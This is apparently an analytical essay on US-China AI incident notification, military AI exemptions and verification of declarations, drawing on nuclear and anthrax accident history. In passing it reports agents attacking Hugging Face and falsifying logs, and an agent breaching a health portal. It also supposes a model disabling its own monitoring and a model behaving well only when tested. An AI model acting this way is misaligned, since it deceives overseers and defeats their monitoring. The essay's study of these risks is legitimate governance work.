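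Bessent described the channel in November as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release.

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what notice each side would give. The experts whom VOA interviewed suggested different triggers:

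- Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected notice when an AI agent gained unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, included unexpected behavior during AI research as well as deliberate attacks.

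Triolo's trigger would produce many more notices than Chan's, because an agent can enter a website without damaging it. Sisson's trigger would cover accidents confined to the laboratory, which a government would have the least reason to report.

The channel seems to have made little public progress since the November summit. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on the 27th. By early December, neither government appeared to have published an account of that round or any rules for the channel.

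### Does the channel cover military accidents?

The September statements neither include nor exclude military AI. The Shenzhen understanding on human involvement in military decisions doesn't fill this gap, since nothing published about it concerns accidents.

Other evidence suggests that the channel is mainly civilian. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the September round, are economic officials. United Daily News reported that the two sides were preparing the next round within their trade consultations. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) lists faster work on military crisis communications as a separate result of the September summit.

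The armed forces have their own talks. Defense officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and a maritime group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The maritime group discussed unsafe encounters, and a memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished. An accident at a classified data center could therefore be covered by neither the channel run by economic officials nor the military talks, which deal mostly with ships and aircraft.

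Even if both governments wanted the agreement to cover military accidents, they would have to connect their technical specialists with officials who have political authority. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The specialists who know how to test advanced models often lack that authority, while the officials who have it cannot evaluate the models themselves. Classification would widen this gap, because either group might lack clearance for the program where the accident happened.

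In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing body that draws on the experience of the maritime talks. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues when they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and both see some value in talking. Regular meetings would at least let officials agree on triggers and contacts before they need them.

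### The two nuclear accident agreements

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not warn other countries. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away detected the radiation on 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening.

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later. If radioactive material from an accident has crossed, or may cross, a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety, a party must notify the states that the accident may affect. It must give the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly supply the available information that would help other states limit the harm. It can provide some of this information in confidence.

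The Convention applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", so it has no exemption for a submarine's reactor. But its list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, parties "may notify" others of accidents they have no duty to report. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT said they would voluntarily report accidents with their weapons.

An explosion in August 2019 showed how little outsiders may learn about a secret weapon. Five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, died during a test on the White Sea, and radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Rosatom mentioned work on an "isotope power source" but did not identify the weapon. In October, an American official said the explosion had followed a nuclear reaction during the recovery of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Other countries had no strong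 claim to an explanation under the Convention, because nobody had shown that the release posed a significant danger abroad.

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union made a binding commitment to report some weapons accidents to each other. Their agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war requires each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation, or any sign of interference with missile warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. Urgent messages go mainly through the hotline between the two capitals.

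The 1971 agreement therefore covers the secret weapons that the 1986 Convention leaves to each government's discretion, but only when failing to report an accident could start a war. The government need not explain how the weapon works or why it was there. Both agreements base the duty to report largely on an accident's consequences for other countries. An AI agreement could do the same by requiring notice whenever an AI system seriously disrupts computers abroad, whether a company or an army runs it. The exemption for military declarations would remain, but it would not cover accidents that harm other countries.

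A duty to report accidents would be harder to apply to software than to radiation releases. Radiation levels have agreed units, and scientists can often trace a release using monitoring stations and weather data. For software, governments would have to decide how many computers, or which ones, an AI agent must disrupt before the duty applies.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to the secret Soviet biological weapons program. Local doctors identified the disease only about a week later, after an autopsy. Officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat.

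The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980, and Moscow repeated the story about meat. Soviet doctors presented it again to American scientists in 1988. Some listeners, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible because anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in that region.

The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but the pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg kept tissue samples and notes. These showed damage to lymph nodes in the victims' chests, which meant the victims had inhaled the spores rather than eaten them. In May 1992 President Yeltsin acknowledged that military work had caused the outbreak.

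Meselson then took a team to the city. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), he and his colleagues mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone about 4 kilometers long that began at the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April.

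The Soviet government denied the anthrax leak for 13 years but admitted the Chernobyl accident within three days. It had much more to lose by admitting the leak, because its weapons program violated a treaty. The spores also stayed inside the country, so no foreign laboratory could detect them the way a Swedish plant had detected radiation from Chernobyl.

An accident inside a classified AI program could be at least as easy to deny. Suppose a model at Eastholm, Velmora's military data center, disables its own monitoring during a test, and engineers shut it down. The only evidence would be logs that Velmora could delete, with no victims to map or tissue samples to examine. Other governments would probably hear of it only if an engineer talked.

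### Delays without classification

In 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal, VOA reports. OpenAI acknowledged the intrusion, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Military secrecy gave nobody a reason to stay silent, because a company's agent had entered a civilian system in a friendly country. Even without such secrecy, someone has to notice an intrusion, work out which developer's agent caused it, and decide whom to tell.

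The Australian breach became public after a larger case that shows how long these steps can take. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible only four days later, on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026.

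A government would take at least as long to learn of such an accident from a company, and longer if the company had no duty to report it. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

If the same accident happened at Eastholm, its commander would also have to inform the defense ministry. The ministry would need permission to share classified facts, first with the officials who run the channel and then with a foreign government. Those approvals could take days, while an agent can spread across a network in hours. An agreement could shorten the delay by having governments approve a standard warning in advance, so an officer on duty would only have to fill in the details.

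### Which accidents would a state disclose?

The comparison between Chernobyl and Sverdlovsk suggests that a government is more likely to report an accident if it crosses a border and others can trace it. A government also has a strong reason to report an accident that a rival could mistake for an attack.

Suppose that reporting an accident would do Velmora 10 units of harm, through lost secrecy and embarrassment. If it stays silent and the affected country traces the accident, the harm is 30. Velmora gains by reporting only if the chance of being traced is above 10 / 30, or about 33 percent. Now suppose that silence also brings a 3 percent chance of a retaliatory strike that would do 500 units of harm, and that a report would remove this danger. The expected harm from retaliation is 15, which is more than the 10 from reporting, so Velmora should report even if it thinks the affected country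 will never find proof.

The likely responses to four accidents at Eastholm follow from the same reasoning, though they are judgments and not forecasts from data:

| Accident | Effect abroad | Could others trace it? | Could it look like an attack? | Velmora's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model disables its monitoring in a closed test | None | Only through a leak | No | Silence |
| Thieves copy the model's weights | None until someone uses them | Hard | No | Silence, or a private warning to allies |
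| A cyber agent disrupts foreign hospitals | Serious | Often, given time | Yes | Private notice, perhaps only after the victims complain |
| A cyber agent enters a rival's missile warning network | Potentially catastrophic | Perhaps | Very easily | Urgent notice between leaders |

The third and fourth accidents are less likely with a model that only analyzes documents on a classified network. A model that armed forces use for cyber operations has to reach outside computers, so it is more likely to cause accidents abroad. Velmora would also especially want to hide the existence of such a model.

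The closed test might matter most to other developers, because it could reveal a dangerous tendency before it hurts anyone. But Velmora would have little reason to report the test, and an incident channel that covered only harm abroad would not require a report.

### Warning of the effect without naming the program

Velmora could lose less by reporting if it told other countries only what they need to know. Its notice might list the affected systems, when the intrusion began, the network addresses the agent was using, and how to block it. The notice would leave out Eastholm, the model and the purpose of the test. If this cut the loss from 10 to 4, Velmora would gain by warning others whenever the chance of being traced was above about 13 percent, even if there were no danger of retaliation.

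An American intelligence agency once gave a similar warning to a company. *The Washington Post* reported in 2017 that the National Security Agency had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years before it learned that someone had stolen its hacking tool. The agency told Microsoft about the flaw without publicly admitting that the tool was its own, and the company released a patch that March. An unknown group published the tool in April, and in May criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals and many other victims. Many customers had not installed the patch, although it had been available for two months.

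The agency also could no longer use the flaw on computers that had the repair. A warning about an AI agent could have the same effect, since a rival that knew how to block the agent would know something about its methods. Triolo expects that how long an incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. A government would hesitate to send technical details if it thought the recipient would use them against its other operations.

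The recipient would have reason for doubt too, because a state that had attacked deliberately could also call the attack an accident. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, said it was unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not deliberate. Velmora's claim would be more credible if Velmora stopped the agent at once and gave the recipient information that made Velmora's own later attacks harder. The recipient could check both within hours, without learning where the agent came from.

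A false explanation can discredit a notice that is partly true. In February 2023, the United States announced that a Chinese balloon was over its territory. China's foreign ministry then expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had drifted off course. American officials called it a surveillance balloon, and the United States shot it down the next day. General Mark Milley, then America's senior military officer, later said that winds had probably blown it off course. China's account of the route may therefore have been true, but it came late and alongside a claim about the balloon's purpose that American officials did not believe. Velmora would do better to say nothing about its agent's purpose than to invent a civilian one.

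## What is self-reporting worth if military AI goes undeclared?

An agreement could produce detailed reports on commercial AI every year and leave the armed forces out of all of them. A critic might argue that such reports are worse than nothing:

1. The greatest danger from AI lies in military work.
2. States leave that work out of their reports.
3. The reports therefore miss the greatest danger.
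4. People who read them feel safer and become less careful.

Governments that accepted this argument would do better to reject the agreement and rely on their own intelligence services. Each step of the argument has some truth in it, but not enough to support the conclusion.

### Does the greatest danger lie in military work?

Leaving military AI undeclared clearly makes self-reporting less useful against some dangers. If a cyber agent enters another country's missile warning network, or a targeting system mistakes a bus for a tank, the system probably belongs to an army. Reports on commercial AI would not have covered how that army tested it.

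For other dangers, companies matter more. Developers are most likely to lose control of a model that is more capable than any before it, and American companies very probably have better models than American agencies do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI. Criminals and terrorists can also get a commercial model more easily than one on a classified network. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that, after the US-China summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors".

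A ministry can make a commercial model more dangerous by removing its refusals or connecting it to weapons. Military work is therefore a large part of the danger, and probably the largest part for anyone worried mainly about war. But the AI work that states would report also carries serious risks.

The value of self-reporting also depends on which military work goes undeclared. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) predicts that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. An agreement that leaves out military data centers therefore gives up much more than one that leaves out the software in drones, where negotiators could have obtained little anyway.

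### How much do the reports leave out?

Velmora's civilian report would cover 160,000 of its 200,000 chips and three of its four large training runs. Chip counts are a poor measure of danger, and the fourth run, at the Eastholm military data center, might have produced the country's most dangerous model. But other governments would still have good reason to want to know about the three reported runs.

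They can also learn something about Velmora's armed forces from those three runs. Suppose the company that owns Northport reports that its newest model can find serious flaws in widely used software. A rival should assume that Velmora's defense ministry can buy that model, and so that the ministry's cyber units have at least that ability. Their ability may be greater, because the ministry may have trained the model further or built a better one.

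For self-reporting to work when military AI goes undeclared, armed forces must keep buying their best models from companies, and the duty to report must begin when a company trains a model rather than when it releases one.

### Do readers take false comfort?

Some people mistake a partial declaration for a complete one, as John Kerry did when he took the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons for the removal of all of them. An AI agreement could reduce this risk with little effort by requiring each report to state on its first page that it leaves out defense work.

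Even a reader who knows about the gap may misjudge how reassuring a clean report should be. Suppose a rival of Tarvonia thinks there is a 30 percent chance that Tarvonia has a secret program to train a frontier model. The rival's intelligence services would find such a program 20 percent of the time, and they never raise a false alarm. If they look and find nothing, the chance that the program exists falls only slightly:

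(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent.

Now suppose that Tarvonia has to declare its data centers, and that reviewers can compare the list with chip sales and satellite images and ask about gaps. If this raises the chance of detection to 60 percent and still nobody finds anything, the estimate falls by half:

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 percent.

Declarations help even though Tarvonia would never admit to a secret program in one. They make it more informative when a search finds nothing.

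The gain disappears if the program is inside an exempt military site. Reviewers are not allowed to enter the site or ask what its chips do, so only the intelligence services can find the program, and they still have a 20 percent chance of doing so.

| Situation | Chance of detection | Estimate after nobody finds anything |
|---|---|---|
| No declarations | 20% | 26% |
| Declarations cover every site | 60% | 15% |
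| Any program would be in an exempt site | 20% | 26% |
| Any program is equally likely to be in an exempt site or elsewhere | 40% on average | 20% |

In the last row, a clean result also changes where the rival should expect the program to be. If the program exists, there is now a two-thirds chance that it is in the exempt site, because reviewers would probably have found it anywhere else. But Tarvonia can choose the location, and if it understands the rules it will choose the exempt site, so a careful rival should keep its estimate close to 26 percent.

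A minister who reads the clean report and forgets the exemption will put the chance of a program at 15 percent when the evidence supports 26. That difference is false comfort. The report has made the minister overconfident, though it has not made the minister's information worse.

The assumption that reviewers never raise false alarms matters more for alarms than for clean results. If reviewers wrongly accused an innocent state 5 percent of the time, the estimated chance of a program after a clean result under full declarations would still be about 15 percent. But after an alarm, the chance would be 84 percent instead of 100 percent, which may not be enough to justify sanctions.

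### A shorter list of suspects

The 60 percent in the example is invented, but declarations could plausibly raise the chance of detection by shortening the search. Koopmanschap and Barten expect states to declare most existing chips when they join an agreement. Monitors would then only have to look for the rest.

Suppose analysts find 50 buildings in Tarvonia with enough power and cooling to be large AI data centers. Tarvonia declares 43 commercial sites, which leaves seven. If six of those are exempt military sites that Tarvonia does not identify, the analysts can't tell which building is the seventh. If Tarvonia discloses only the locations of the six, one building is left unexplained. It may not be an AI data center, since other businesses use power in the same way. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, some of which use up to 500 megawatts.

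Declarations also give monitors something to compare with other records. Baker and colleagues suggest asking data center suppliers, which sell many specialized components besides chips. If a firm has sold cooling plants for 45 sites and Tarvonia has declared 43, reviewers know whom to ask about the other two. Inspectors could also check declared sites for hidden rooms that might hold undeclared chips.

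Ruling out declared sites helps inspectors find undeclared ones only if data centers stand out from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with 1,000 H100s would probably have air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 would fit into a 12-meter container. So many places could hold sites this small that ruling out the declared ones hardly helps.

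Monitors could at least use different methods for declared and undeclared programs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research and separates those for finding covert projects from those for monitoring organizations that states have declared. Routine checks at declared organizations could let governments use more of their intelligence work to find undeclared ones.

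### What happens after someone exposes a false report?

A declaration commits a government to a claim that others may later disprove. Whether this deters lying depends partly on whether outsiders can observe what the claim describes.

The Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk is a good example. The 1972 treaty on missile defenses required early-warning radars to stand at the edge of a country's territory and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was 700 kilometers from the nearest border, with Mongolia, and pointed northeast across Siberia. Moscow said for years that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States linked the dispute to progress on future arms agreements, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to get rid of the radar (Chayes and Chayes, *On Compliance*, 1993).

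The treaty restricted the radar's position and direction, and satellites could photograph both. Moscow's explanation was about the radar's purpose, which could not be photographed. If the rule had banned radars "intended for" missile defense, the argument might have gone on indefinitely. An AI agreement that forbade a military data center to train large models would be similarly hard to verify, whereas a rule against undeclared sites of more than 10 megawatts would be easier to check, as the radar rule was.

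Exposing a violation also has to lead to consequences. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited the size of warships, the Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20 percent heavier than their governments had announced. The United States missed most of Japan's violations. When American officials knew of or suspected a violation, domestic politics discouraged them from responding.

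*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses this case to argue that transparency matters mainly through the reaction it provokes. Chayes and Chayes argue that transparency can deter a violation even if nobody would impose sanctions, because a state that expects to be discovered also expects to gain less. That is reasonable for a secret weapon whose value depends on surprise, but less persuasive for an AI model that writes software or translates messages, which would be just as useful after other governments learned about it.

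Under an exemption there is no false statement to expose, so a leak about Eastholm would embarrass Velmora without proving that it had lied.

### Does reporting change how governments behave?

Chayes and Chayes also offer the best case for starting with modest reports. They assume that governments generally try to keep their agreements, though they admit that nobody can prove this from statistics. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow its rules routinely because they don't have time to reconsider every obligation. Anyone who wants to break the rules openly has to persuade colleagues whose job is to carry them out.

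On this view, states mostly break treaties because the text is ambiguous, because they lack money or trained staff, or because change takes time. The record on reporting fits this view fairly well. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires its parties to report how much of these chemicals they use. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the parties had fully met that requirement. Experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not collect the data without help. The parties worked hard to fix the problem, with some success.

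A first AI report could have similar effects. Velmora would need an office that knows where its large data centers are, the legal power to ask companies about them, and people who can tell a training run from ordinary use. Once these exist, a later agreement could require more. Governments built up the ozone rules this way. A 1985 convention contained no cuts, the Montreal Protocol two years later required a 50 percent cut in the main chemicals, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out.

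Downs and colleagues draw a much less hopeful lesson from the same protocol. Most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it, and Downs and colleagues cite research that found it mainly recorded reductions polluters were already willing to make. States choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may show only that they signed treaties that were easy to comply with. They compare this with a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, perhaps because it has switched to simpler music.

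A treaty's "depth" is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty. To sustain a 5 percent cut, each only has to threaten to abandon cooperation for two periods after a breach. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

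The history of arms control gives them some support. The first US-Soviet agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at their existing number when the United States was building none. The second, in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. START I made real cuts, but the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so it's hard to know how many of those weapons Moscow would have kept without a treaty.

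Chayes and Chayes mention a case that helps their critics. The members of the whaling convention fully complied with the quotas its commission set, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

For commercial AI, the warning about shallow treaties is mostly right. Leading developers already publish a good deal about their models, so a high filing rate would be little evidence of how governments behave under pressure. But a treaty's depth is how much it changes conduct, and a report can be useful without doing that. If Velmora has never counted its large data centers, requiring it to list them would give other governments new information, even if the requirement is easy to meet.

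For classified work, Downs and colleagues have the stronger case. Declaring Eastholm would be a large departure from what Velmora would otherwise do, so a routine of reporting is unlikely to be enough. Velmora would need to expect a real loss if it stayed silent, such as losing access to the other side's data or to imported chips. The new reporting office would not help much either if none of its staff had clearance for Eastholm. It could spend ten years improving its civilian figures without learning that the site exists. The habit of reporting would spread to military work only if the defense ministry had its own cleared officials prepare figures under the same rules, even if those figures stayed secret at first.

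Chayes and Chayes argue that the acceptable level of compliance with a treaty depends on how heavily the other parties rely on that compliance, so treaties on national security should demand more. By that standard, a government that reads Velmora's reports only to learn about commercial AI risks little if they omit Eastholm. But a government that stops its own military training runs because Velmora has promised to do the same could lose a war as a result.

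### Can rivals share safety findings?

Reports could also pass on knowledge about how to make AI safer, much like the exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects from the US-China dialogue.

Suppose a company in Velmora discovers that its model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, and publishes a way to detect this behavior. Engineers in a rival's classified program can use the method on their own model without telling anyone. Published findings like this can benefit undeclared military work because the secret program only has to receive the information.

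Findings flow only one way, because if engineers at Eastholm made the discovery, it would probably stay there. Governments also have to choose findings to share that prevent accidents without helping an attacker. A better way to protect model weights from thieves would qualify, but a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would not. A method that makes a military model more reliable is a harder case because it also makes the model a better weapon, though a rival might still prefer an enemy whose systems do what their commanders intend.

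### What can a government learn from talks alone?

Some former American officials think talking to China is worthwhile even if neither side discloses much. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going" with AI, including its successes and failures.

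This is plausible, because even without receiving data, a government can learn from whom the other side sends, which questions they have prepared for, and what they refuse to discuss. At the Geneva talks in 2024, the United States brought technical experts but China sent foreign policy specialists, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Chinese side turned to export controls, so American officials could at least conclude that chips mattered more to Beijing than the risks they had come to discuss.

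The Carnegie Endowment considers those talks a failure because they produced no meaningful progress. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits them with a later agreement, presumably the statement in Lima that November about human control over nuclear weapons. But the leaders might have made that statement without the Geneva meeting, so it is only modest evidence that talks lead to results.

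This benefit could disappear. Chu also argued that without talks, the United States would be less able to understand China's vulnerabilities or exploit them, and a Chinese official who read that would have good reason to send diplomats again instead of engineers. Talks are most informative when both sides send people who know how the systems work, but those people will speak freely only about subjects on which a frank answer does their country little harm. Those subjects probably include how to test a commercial chatbot, but not what the armed forces use it for.

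### Which treatment of classified work leaves the most value?

An honest aggregate declaration leaves other governments the most, an open exemption leaves less, and a program that a state hides in breach of its duties leaves the least:

| Treatment | What other governments still have |
|---|---|
| Aggregate declaration | Civilian reports, plus the rough size of the military program |
| Exemption | Civilian reports, and the knowledge that military work is missing |
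| Concealment | Civilian reports, and misplaced confidence that they cover everything |

An aggregate declaration lets Tarvonia's rivals notice a sharp increase in its military chips and gives reviewers a figure to check against chip production and sales records. An exemption provides neither, but rivals know what the report leaves out and can prepare for the worst. Concealment ranks last because it misleads even careful readers. If Tarvonia had to declare every site but hid its program, a clean report would lower a careful rival's estimate of the program's likelihood to 15 percent.

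False totals would change this ranking. If Tarvonia declared 160,000 military chips but had 260,000, and nobody could check, its rivals would be better off if it were exempt and declared no total. A state with a single military site might also leave the agreement rather than declare a total that reveals the site's size, and other governments would then lose its civilian reports too. Aggregate declarations therefore rank first only when a state has several sites and outsiders can roughly confirm its total.

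An exemption for military AI would become the worst option if it drew the most advanced commercial work into defense contracts. A state concealing a program has to keep it small enough to hide and keep its suppliers and staff quiet, but an exempt program can grow openly. The civilian reports would become less informative every year as companies moved their best training runs into the exempt program.

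If detection is good, requiring states to declare all their AI programs would be better than exempting military ones, even if some states broke the rule. Assuming each year's search is independent, a hidden program facing a 60 percent chance of detection each year would have only about a 6 percent chance of staying hidden for three years. With a 20 percent chance of detection each year, it would have about a 51 percent chance of staying hidden that long.

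Which figure is closer to the truth depends mainly on the program's size. Monitors could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with up to about 100,000 H100s. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether underwater data centers, another possible hiding place, are feasible at the scale that frontier training needs. For a program of Eastholm's size, an open exemption is probably better than a duty that Velmora could break with little risk. A duty to declare is worth more for a program with several hundred thousand chips, because other governments would very likely find it and could then treat its absence from the report as a violation.
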